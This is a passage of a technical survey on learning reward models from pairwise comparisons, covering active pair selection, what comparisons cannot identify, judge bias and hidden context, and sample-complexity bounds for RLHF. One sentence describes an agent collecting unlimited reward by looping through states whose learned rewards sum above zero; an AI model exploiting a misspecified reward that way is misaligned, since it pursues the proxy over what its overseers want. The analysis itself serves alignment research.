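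tr(I · Σ_D⁻¹) / n,

where the inverse covers only the directions that comparisons can reveal. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over possible true parameters, for any way of learning from the labels. D-optimal design tries to reduce uncertainty in every direction, whereas this criterion gives more weight to errors that would change the policy.

In the toy model with β = 1 and a separate score for each output, the trace is 2.63 for random pairs and 0.86 if we compare the six pairs of different outputs equally often. The equal split would need about a third as many labels. This reduction is smaller than the tenfold reduction for estimating the gap between BB and AA, because the best policy produces BB only 8% of the time, so errors in BB's score affect it less.

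The criterion depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so the practical version uses the frozen model's parameters instead. Han and colleagues prove that this loses little if the frozen model is close to the best policy. Σ_D also leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so the design can be computed before there are any labels to estimate p from, but it may choose pairs for which the preferred output is already almost certain.

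In simulations that matched the theory, the practical design did almost as well as one that used the true parameters. Choosing answers in proportion to their probability under the frozen model did badly and hardly improved with more labels. In a test with 200 prompts and 16 candidate answers each, the practical design's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier optimal-design method, and 58% to 61% smaller than that of a single-batch version of ActiveDPO. If the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, as in the theory, the practical design would need fewer labels to match these methods, by roughly the same percentages.

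For real language models, Han and colleagues use the frozen model's hidden representation of the last token as the features. They tested two ways of choosing pairs on film reviews with GPT-2-large, scoring the results with a sentiment classifier. The first chose 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with a single pair of answers. The second chose one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. At the same distance from the frozen model, both gave more positive reviews than arbitrarily chosen pairs did.

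They also selected from 160,800 existing pairs of chatbot answers to train Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers to new prompts with answers people had already preferred. The model trained on selected pairs won these comparisons more often than the one trained on arbitrary pairs. This is weaker evidence for selecting among a frozen model's outputs, because the pairs came from a public dataset. The two budgets the paper reports in detail also used 50% and 60% of the pairs, which left the design little room to be selective. Neither language-model experiment compared the design with another selection rule or measured how many labels it saved. A practical advantage of the design is that judges can label the whole batch at once, whereas Thompson sampling needs labels back before it can choose well.

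### Large savings and negative results

The early experiments in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) closely match the frozen-model setting. The researchers kept Gemini Nano fixed, sampled 100 answers to each prompt and chose two for a simulated judge to compare. The judge's utilities came from a larger model trained on human preferences. An ensemble of ten small networks learned from the judge's choices. To test the ensemble, the researchers used it to pick the best of 100 answers to each new prompt and measured how often the judge preferred that pick to an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano.

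With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling performed as well as random pairs did with 30,000. It also beat a rule that favoured answers with high predicted scores but ignored uncertainty. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of answers that already looked poor.

In a follow-up from the same group, Asghari and colleagues used infomax with 16 candidates and an ensemble of 100. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the performance of a conventional method that used 200,000. But they also updated the language model as labels arrived, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. They extrapolated their estimate of a thousandfold saving at a million labels from fitted curves.

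Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the same rules can do worse than chance. They compared the rules using candidates from 30 models and a language model as the judge. They then used the resulting comparisons to train a new reward model, tested on RewardBench 2, and to train a language model with DPO, tested on four other benchmarks. The table gives the improvement over the starting model.

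| How the pair is chosen | Reward model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Infomax | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| One plausible utility's favourite against another's least favourite | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest gap under optimistic estimates | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences in results below 0.02 for the reward model and 0.008 for the DPO model as noise. By that standard, infomax was no better than random pairs for reward modelling and worse for DPO. The last two rules, which look for large differences in quality, did best. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these rules gave better results than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the full dataset collected without active selection.

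Melikidze and colleagues found that Thompson sampling did badly because it often paired two strong answers, which gave a weak training signal. It did well in the study by Dwaracherla and colleagues, who tested their reward model on choosing among one model's answers, where small differences between good answers matter more. Their test is closer to how a frozen model is used, but neither study used human judges.

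Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain over random selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Their rule chose prompts with varied answers and then pairs with a large predicted gap, while DPO kept updating the model. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the rule won no more often than random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It prevented some training runs with the small Gemma-2B model from badly damaging the model's general abilities. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own samples are already informative enough. This could help explain the contrast with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the selection rules chose among answers from 30 models of very different quality.

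### The candidate pool

Generating 100 answers for every labelled pair adds to the cost. Let g be the cost of generating an answer and ℓ the cost of a label. A random pair costs 2g + ℓ, while a pair chosen from 100 answers costs 100g + ℓ, plus the cost of scoring them. If selection cuts the number of labels tenfold, it saves money only when ℓ is more than about 9g. A label from a person who has to read two long answers will usually cost far more than 9g, but one from an AI judge may not. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that generating answers from 30 models for each prompt was expensive, and suggest choosing which models to query before generating anything.

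A larger pool is also more likely to contain a good output, and a selection rule can only send the judge outputs that are in the pool. The chance that the pool contains BB is 4% with two draws, 15% with eight, 28% with 16 and 87% with 100.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) derive a similar limit in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*. They choose which steps in a fixed record of an agent's behaviour to label with rewards, rather than which outputs to compare. Their bound on the learned policy's shortfall has two terms. One depends only on the recorded behaviour, so no choice of labels can reduce it. The other depends on how uncertain the rewards are in the situations the best policy would encounter. Labelling wherever uncertainty is highest can therefore waste labels on situations that no good policy would reach. Their method selects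 steps that are uncertain and also likely to lead to states that currently seem valuable.

For a frozen language model, the recorded behaviour corresponds to the pool of sampled outputs. Drawing more outputs enlarges the pool, but some answers may still be too rare to appear in it. No judge will have compared those answers with anything, so the reward model can score them only from their features.

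## What comparisons cannot reveal about a utility

More labels make û more precise, but some facts about the utility remain unknown however many we collect. To find them, suppose we know the exact probability that the judge chooses each output in every pair we show. A fact about the utility is identifiable if these probabilities determine it. If two utilities predict the same probabilities for every pair, we cannot determine which one is the judge's with any fitting method.

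### What stays open with unlimited data

Choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same number c(x) to the utility of every answer to prompt x doesn't change the choice probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. If û gives 3 to a poem written for one prompt and 1 to a proof written for another, those scores aren't evidence that the poem is better.

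Comparisons also cannot reveal the scale of the utility. Let τ measure how noisy the judge is, so that the probability of preferring y to y' is σ((u(x,y) − u(x,y'))/τ). A judge with τ = 1 who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and so does a judge with τ = 10 who values them at 10 and 0. The Bradley–Terry model sets τ = 1 by convention, which fixes the unit of utility.

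*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each output an average utility and its own noise level. Multiplying all the averages and noise levels by the same positive number doesn't change any choice probability. The paper fixes both the shift and the scale by adding labels for whether a single output's utility exceeds each of two thresholds. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", and the noise is normally distributed. If an output passes the first threshold 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time, its average utility must be 1 and its standard deviation 1.

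Another gap appears when judges never compare outputs from one group with outputs from another. We can then add the same number to every utility in one group without changing any choice probability. In the toy model, suppose judges compare only AA with AB and BB with BA. We learn that AA is 1 better than AB and BB is 2 better than BA, but not whether BB is better than AA. Comparing AB with BA as well would link the groups and determine every difference in utility. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if a chain of comparisons connects all the outputs and some utility fits the choices, that utility is unique up to one added constant. The constant for each prompt is an example of this gap, because judges don't compare answers to different prompts.

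Outputs that the frozen model never produces never appear in a comparison. If BB never appeared and every output had a separate score, any value of u(BB) would fit the comparisons. A more restricted reward model would give a definite value, but only because of the restriction. If the reward is a sum over the two tokens, BB must be worth 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which makes it the worst output. If the reward depends only on whether the tokens match, BB must be worth 1, the same as AA. Both models fit the other three outputs perfectly, but neither gives BB its true value of 2.

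Comparisons also cannot reveal how much the judge cares about something that never varies between outputs. If a frozen model always writes formal English, for example, comparing its answers cannot show how much the judge would like slang. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents in simulated environments, with rewards that are weighted sums of features. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed down the weights more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops did. But even unlimited feedback from a single environment left some ambiguity, which other environments could reduce.

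In practice, groups of outputs are often weakly linked rather than completely separate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure the strength of these links in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They look for two candidate utilities that nearly agree on the compared pairs but differ as much as possible on the answers to be scored. The worst such case defines the connectivity of the data. If connectivity is zero, even unlimited comparisons cannot distinguish the two utilities. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity to the test answers, and models trained on them were 74% and 75% accurate. SHP had the highest connectivity and its model reached 78%, while the model trained on UltraFeedback's own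 training pairs reached 82%. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the 82% to UltraFeedback's larger gaps between scores, so connectivity is only part of what makes comparisons useful.

How much each gap matters depends on what we do with û.

| What stays open | Choosing among answers to one prompt | Trade-offs across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | No effect | No effect on which policy has the highest average utility |
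| One scale for all prompts | No effect on best-of-N; like changing β for the tilted distribution | Like changing β everywhere |
| A different scale for each prompt | No effect on best-of-N; like changing β for that prompt | Can change which policy is best |
| Offsets between unlinked groups of answers | Can change the best answer | Can change which policy is best |
| Utilities of outputs never sampled | No effect until such an output turns up | No effect until a policy produces such outputs |

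The constants don't change how policies compare across prompts, because they raise every policy's average utility by the same amount, the average of c(x). Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that two utilities give the same preferences between language models exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt. The constants do matter when deciding whether the best answer found is good enough to send. Judges can settle this if sending nothing is one of the options they compare.

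### Token rewards and length

Token rewards have an extra problem when judges compare fragments instead of complete outputs, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose the two fragments in each comparison have the same length, and we add a constant c to the reward for every step. Both totals rise by the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. But complete runs of behaviour can differ in length, so the constant favours longer runs if c is positive and shorter runs if it is negative. One of their examples is a grid world where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every step, the reward becomes +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

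Adding 0.01 to the reward for each token raises the total for a 300-token answer by 2 more than the total for a 100-token answer. If the judge finds the two answers equally good, this changes the predicted probability that the judge chooses the longer one from 50% to 88%. Comparisons of complete answers with different lengths therefore determine the constant, but comparisons of fragments that are all 50 tokens long would not. In the toy model every output has two tokens, so adding a constant does not change the predicted choices.

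In follow-up work, Knox and colleagues suggest treating a finished run as if it continued with steps of zero reward, and including some of those steps in the fragments. Judges then compare stopping with going on, which determines the constant. In 30 small grid worlds, adding these steps gave much better policies when a learner used advantages as rewards. Without them, the constant is arbitrary, and if the learned rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop forever.

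A utility for complete answers avoids this problem within an answer, but not in a conversation, where the prompt is everything said so far and each reply affects how many more there will be. A system that maximised the sum of û over all its replies would also be adding up the constants c(x), so it could prolong or shorten conversations for reasons unrelated to what the judge wants. Knox and colleagues also note that comparisons of single steps don't determine the discount factor, which sets how much a later reply counts. Standard practice avoids both problems by optimising each reply on its own.

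### When no single utility fits

So far the judge's choices have followed the Bradley–Terry model for some utility, which real choices may not do. Let ℓ(A,B) be the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals u(A) − u(B), so the log-odds around any cycle cancel:

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = 0.

Xing proves the converse as well. If the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle, some utility fits all the choices exactly.

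According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model holds if the winners and losers for a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions. The utility of an answer is then the log of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Some artificial datasets break this independence because each winning answer is an edited version of the losing one, so the model may not suit them.

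Maximum likelihood returns a utility even when none fits the judges' choices. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this utility's predicted choice probabilities are the closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often judges compare it. They checked this in a simulation by altering a judge's choices so that no utility fitted them but the closest utility stayed the same. The fitted utility approached the closest one for both the original and the altered judge. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered judge and 2.8 for the original.

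The closest utility can rank the outputs wrongly even when the majority is right about every pair. In an example from Xing, the true order of three answers is A, B, C. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted utilities are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because its large lead over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

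Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The analysis used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single utility was correct and only sampling noise produced cycles. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008), but after correcting for noise, the best single utility lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. The votes combine many people and prompts, which can produce cycles even if each person's choices on each prompt fit a utility. The analysis also ranks whole chatbots, so it is weak evidence about how well a utility fits the answers to a particular prompt.

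### Judges with different aims

Most preference datasets combine choices by many people, and the reward model's input doesn't include who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this problem and uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from that input, including the judge's identity and the instructions the judge received.

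Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to judges' pooled choices provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, if the judges compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each output its own score. The Borda count is a voting rule. In an election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to the last, and the candidate with the most points wins. For comparisons, an output's Borda count is its average probability of being chosen over another output.

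At the maximum of the likelihood, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An output's predicted wins rise with its score, so outputs with higher scores must have more wins.

The same argument applies when we draw both outputs in each pair independently from the frozen model. The fit then ranks each output by its probability of beating a fresh draw from that model, so the ranking depends on what else the model tends to produce. In the example with A, B and C, even with the judges' preferences unchanged, A ranks first if C makes up less than about 26% of the model's outputs, and B ranks first if C makes up more.

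A Borda count can also differ from average utility because it doesn't measure how strongly each judge prefers one output to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to college and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the judges have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the choices are for leaving it out, so the fitted utility is higher for the output that omits it.

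No other method could always do better with the same data. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4 and leaving the grant out would be right, but every choice in the data would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility in general, even with unlimited comparisons. They also show that the fitted ranking usually matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed across outputs. The grant does not meet this condition because its value varies much more between students than that of most other advice.

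Noise in each judge's choices doesn't generally solve this problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that Bradley–Terry choices from one judge reveal that judge's utilities up to a shift, but that unlabelled choices from many judges are a mixture. If each judge provides only one comparison, nobody can sort the choices by judge and fit a utility to each.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixed aims using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, and counted how often the harmful answer scored higher. This happened for 52% of prompts with a model trained on helpfulness, 4% with one trained on harmlessness and 25% with one trained on both. The harmlessness model did no better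 than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts, so neither aim can replace the other.

Their remedy is to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single number, and then score the answer by a value near the bottom of that distribution. With one version, the harmful answer scored higher for only 13% of prompts. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data. Giving controversial answers a low score makes sense when people disagree about harm, but the same rule could penalise mentioning the Pell Grant, because students disagree about that too. When researchers know which aim each judge had in mind, they would do better to fit a separate utility for each aim and decide openly how to weigh them.

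### Trade-offs that rankings cannot settle

Even if a single judge never makes a mistake, their comparisons of outcomes do not show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take 0 for certain or gamble, with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The judge always prefers winning to 0, and 0 to losing. These preferences are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

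Choosing a policy for a language model is a similar gamble, because we don't know which prompts will arrive. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats a trained model as a collection of strategies for answering, such as working carefully with many checks or going straight to the answer. Further training only changes which strategy the model uses for which prompts, and the model can't tell every prompt apart. In the paper's simplest example, the model has to use one strategy for three different prompts. The table shows one set of utilities that fits the example.

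| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The third strategy has the highest total but is not the best on any prompt, so the Borda count ranks the first highest. If the third strategy's utilities were instead 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the rankings on all three prompts would be the same, but its total would be 1.1 and the first strategy would be best. A method that uses only rankings can't be right in both cases.

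Zhao and colleagues prove that this loss can be large. For any pretrained model with m strategies and any learning algorithm, there is a utility for which the best achievable policy outperforms the learned one by a factor of order √m. This holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited, noiseless comparisons as it learns, provided there are far more possible prompts than strategies or internal representations.

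This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't measure how much a typical utility loses. It also depends on the model having to treat different prompts alike. If we could choose a strategy separately for each prompt, rankings would be enough to pick the best one every time. Best-of-N does something close to this with a frozen model. In the example, it would return an answer from the first strategy on two prompts and from the second on the other, for a total of 3, as long as the draws included those answers and û ranked them correctly. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for training a policy than for choosing among finished outputs. But the reward model may have the same limitation. If it can't rank the answers to every prompt correctly, we need to know which mistakes lose the most utility, and we can't learn that from rankings.

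Zhao and colleagues argue that careful reasoning resembles the third strategy. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers from a model, one that rechecked its steps and one that didn't. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Pro, preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This shows that comparisons can discourage checking, but the judge wasn't necessarily wrong, since both answers were correct and the direct one was easier to read. Discouraging checking would do harm on questions where the direct approach fails, and they didn't test those.

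A few numerical ratings would avoid most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor using a number of ratings proportional to (log m)². Telling judges to declare a tie unless one answer is much better also helps if the task has only a few meaningful levels of success.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove a related impossibility with only two prompts. One model is better on the first prompt and another is better on the second. Two developers can agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt is more important. They would make identical comparisons but want different models, so an algorithm that uses only the comparisons cannot give both developers the model they want. This proof also depends on a restricted choice of models, because the developers would agree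 if they could combine the better answers from both.

Such trade-offs occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run, 27% had a higher loss than at the start even though the average loss fell.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking judges how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, all for hypothetical payments, on answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The labelers reported that this took them 6–10% longer than simply choosing. One can then fit û by minimizing the squared difference between û(x,y') − û(x,y) and the stated payment w. Whitfill and Slocum did this with a version of DPO that uses this squared error as its loss.

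The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons alone.

On held-out answers, the model trained on payments predicted payments with 56% less squared error than the one trained on comparisons. Some of this gap may arise because comparisons contain no information about how many dollars a unit of utility is worth. The two models were about equally good at picking the preferred answer (51.6% and 51.1%), but the one trained on payments did better when pairs were weighted by payment (56.7% and 52.8%). It also had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, though both rates were very low (5.9% and 3.8%).

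The gain was larger in a simulation with a strong reward model as the judge, where training on the exact size of each preference achieved 50% more utility than training on comparisons. But the simulated judge always chose the better answer, so the comparisons had none of the noise that might have revealed how strong each preference was.

### Whether noise reveals strength

Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can infer how much more a judge values one answer than another from how often they mistakenly choose the worse one. A judge who prefers one answer 62% of the time values it 0.5 more than the other, and one who prefers it 52.5% of the time values it only 0.1 more. In the example with three strategies, a noisy judge would choose the third strategy over the first 62% of the time on prompt 3, and the first over the third 52.5% of the time on each of the other two prompts. Since 0.5 is more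 than 0.1 + 0.1, we could tell that the third strategy is better overall.

This reply is correct if the Bradley–Terry model holds with the same noise on every prompt. Unlimited comparisons then determine the utility up to a constant for each prompt, and by Whitfill and Slocum's theorem those constants don't affect preferences between models. Their impossibility result and the √m bound both rely on comparisons that contain no information about how strong a preference is.

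Even under the model, though, large differences in utility are hard to estimate from noise in the judge's choices. In the gambling example, a judge would choose 0 over a prize of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000. We would need a huge number of comparisons to tell whether the gamble was worth taking.

More seriously, noise in people's choices may not measure importance at all. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally valuable. They also object that most datasets include each pair only once. Learning from similar pairs partly makes up for this, but it can't recover a difference in importance that doesn't affect how often people choose each answer.

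One of their arguments against the Bradley–Terry model is weaker. It relies on the stated payments being more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution. In the model, the noise in a single comparison is logistic, but the true differences can have any distribution across pairs. The payments came from thousands of different pairs, so they need not follow a logistic distribution even if the model is correct.

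Zhao and colleagues add that we would have to know in advance how noise depends on utility. They consider a judge who chooses y over y' with probability u(y)/[u(y) + u(y')], which is another form of the Bradley–Terry rule with the logarithm of utility in place of utility. These choices reveal only ratios. If two answers are worth 1 and 0.5 on one prompt and 0.01 and 0.005 on another, the judge prefers the better one two-thirds of the time on both, although the first choice matters a hundred times as much. For this kind of judge, they prove that the loss can be of order m, even worse than √m. (The √m bound holds even if the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, which rules out examples like this one.)

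Xing questions whether noise is the same even for different pairs of answers to one prompt. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

ℓ = η + b · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in utility that the judge would see after careful thought, b is how much attention the judge gives to it, and η is a bias towards one answer, for example because it is longer or sounds more confident. A 50–50 split can mean that the answers are equally good (Δ = 0) or that the judge missed an important difference (b = 0). Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as ties.

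If η and b can be different for every pair, we can't learn anything about the utilities from the choices. Any utilities and any levels of attention b fit perfectly if we set η = ℓ − b · Δ for each pair. Even with η fixed at zero, any utilities that agree with the majority on each pair would fit for some levels of attention.

Ordinary assumptions remove much of this freedom. If judges have no bias and attend equally to every pair, their choices determine the utility up to a constant for each prompt and a common scale. But these assumptions are least plausible for comparisons where an error is serious and hard to notice, such as a fluent medical answer with a subtle mistake. More votes on such a pair would only measure the 50–50 split more precisely. Giving judges more time, a reference text or a tool that checks claims could increase b, and their choices would then start to reflect the difference.

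Bias can also reverse a ranking without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 more than a wrong one, the judge's attention is b = 0.5, and the wrong answer's confident tone adds 1 to the log-odds in its favour. The judge then picks the wrong answer with probability σ(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.62. If confidence has the same effect in every comparison, it behaves exactly like part of the utility. The log-odds around every cycle add up to zero, and the reward model predicts held-out choices as well as any model could, but best-of-N would return the confident wrong answer.

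## How many comparisons are needed

A judge can make only a limited number of comparisons, even when unlimited comparisons would determine the utility. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It depends on how complicated the utility is, which outputs the frozen model produces, and how we will use the estimate û. Most results below treat each complete output as one action and assume that the frozen model produced both outputs in every pair.

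### A linear utility

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, start with a utility that is a weighted sum of d known features, u(x,y) = θ · φ(x,y). As in the simplest reward model described earlier, only the d weights in θ are unknown. Let z_i be the difference in features between the two outputs in comparison i, and let

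Σ = (1/n) · Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ

be the average of z zᵀ over the n comparisons. If Σ is invertible, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ constant × (1/s) × √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted utility differences on the pairs the judge compared. It shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

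The bound is much weaker for other pairs. For a new pair whose features differ by z, the error can be √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) times the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. Suppose there are two features, and 99% of the comparisons are between outputs that differ by 1 in the first feature only, while the other 1% are between outputs that differ by 1 in the second only. Then the second weight can be off by 1 even if the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs is 0.1.

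The factor 1/s comes from the Bradley–Terry model. If R is the largest possible difference in utility between two outputs, then

s = 1 / (2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)),

which is the slope of the logistic function at R. The bounds for step rewards had a similar factor, because a judge's choices barely change once one output is far better. Since n has to grow as 1/s², the bound requires about 6 times as many comparisons at R = 2 as it does when all outputs are nearly tied, 1,400 times as many at R = 5, and 30 million times as many at R = 10.

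These factors are too pessimistic for most datasets. With large samples, standard theory divides by s only once, which reduces the last two figures to about 38 and 5,500. Even those apply only if every compared pair is as unequal as possible. If the dataset also includes closer pairs that differ in the same features, the closer pairs provide most of the information.

### Why the highest estimate can be a bad choice

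Suppose the toy model's judge has compared AA and AB thousands of times, but has compared a rare third output, worth 0, with AA only once. AA is worth 1, so the rare output wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, maximum likelihood places it above AA, and a rule that returns the output with the highest estimate will return it. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.27, and more comparisons between AA and AB won't reduce it.

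With enough sampling, any given output will appear many times, but a language model keeps producing new outputs that have appeared only once. If 100 rare outputs worth 0 were each compared with AA once, about 27 would win, and one of those winners would almost certainly have the highest estimated utility. Estimating utility from features that outputs share helps, but rare features then cause the same problem.

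Pessimism avoids this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. Zhu and colleagues form the set of all weights that are consistent with the comparisons at a chosen level of confidence, and score each policy by its average utility under the least favourable weights in the set. For a policy whose outputs have average features φ̄, this score is

(φ̄ − v) · θ̂ − w · √( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄ − v) ),

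where w is the width of the confidence set. In the example, the rare output gets a large penalty and the rule returns AA.

The vector v is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between outputs. If two outputs have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them never tests the weight on the first feature. Without v, that untested weight would give both outputs an unlimited penalty, although it has no effect on which is better. Subtracting the features of a common output, such as (1, 0), from both makes their first feature zero and removes the unlimited penalty.

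Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference can be permanent. They construct a problem with four outputs in which choosing the highest estimate loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks as 1/√n. In general, the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most a constant times

(Λ/s) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where Λ is the square root in the penalty above, evaluated for the best policy. Λ measures coverage in terms of features. It is small if the comparisons test the respects in which the best policy's outputs differ from common ones, even if those exact outputs never appear. As in Jia and colleagues' pessimistic method for step rewards, only the best policy needs good coverage.

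They also prove a lower bound of a constant times Λ · √(d/n), so no method can do much better in the worst case. We therefore need on the order of Λ² · d/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the best average utility, ignoring the factor for the range of utility. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 100.

### Faster rates near the frozen model

If the goal is to maximise J, the average utility minus β times the KL divergence from the frozen model, high accuracy takes fewer comparisons. A policy's shortfall in J is β times its KL divergence to the tilted distribution, and for small errors this is roughly

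(variance of û − u) / (2β),

where the variance is over outputs from the tilted distribution. Errors in û shrink as 1/√n, so their squares shrink as 1/n. In the toy model with β = 1, overrating AA by 0.1 costs 0.0012 and overrating it by 0.2 costs 0.0047, about four times as much. Picking a single output doesn't have this property. If two outputs are 0.1 apart and û is wrong by slightly more than that, we can lose the whole 0.1.

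*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) turned this into the first bound of order 1/ε for such problems with prompts and general utility classes. It also proved that when ε is small, at least about log N/(βε) labels are needed. N is the covering number of the class, the number of candidate utilities needed to approximate every utility in the class closely. For d linear features, log N is roughly d times a logarithm.

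The upper bound had a weakness, which was that the frozen model had to cover every possible output well. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, removed this requirement with pessimism. They define D²(y) as the largest possible squared disagreement between two candidate utilities about output y, divided by their average squared disagreement on the frozen model's outputs. If every output in the toy model has a separate score, D²(y) is 1/π_ref(y), which is 50 for BB. The older bound uses this largest value. The new one uses the average over outputs from the tilted distribution, which is only 6.7 for β = 1. The number of labels needed is then about

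D² · log N / (βε),

with D² now standing for that average.

Pessimism helps here for a slightly different reason. The shortfall in J is at most 1/β times the average squared error of û under some policy between the learned one and the tilted distribution. If û overrates a rare output, this policy can produce that output often, which makes the average squared error large. If û never exceeds u, all its errors are underestimates, and moving from the tilted distribution towards the learned policy shifts probability away from the largest ones. The average squared error is then no larger than under the tilted distribution, so only that distribution needs coverage.

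These results assume that labels are noisy scores, but Zhao and colleagues extend them to comparisons. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) also proves the 1/ε rate for Bradley–Terry comparisons between pairs of the frozen model's outputs. Its bound has an extra factor of exp(B) when utilities range from 0 to B.

The faster rate starts only at high accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε², which are equal at ε = β. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1. Both expressions are 100 at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.01, 1/(βε) is 1,000 and 1/ε² is 10,000.

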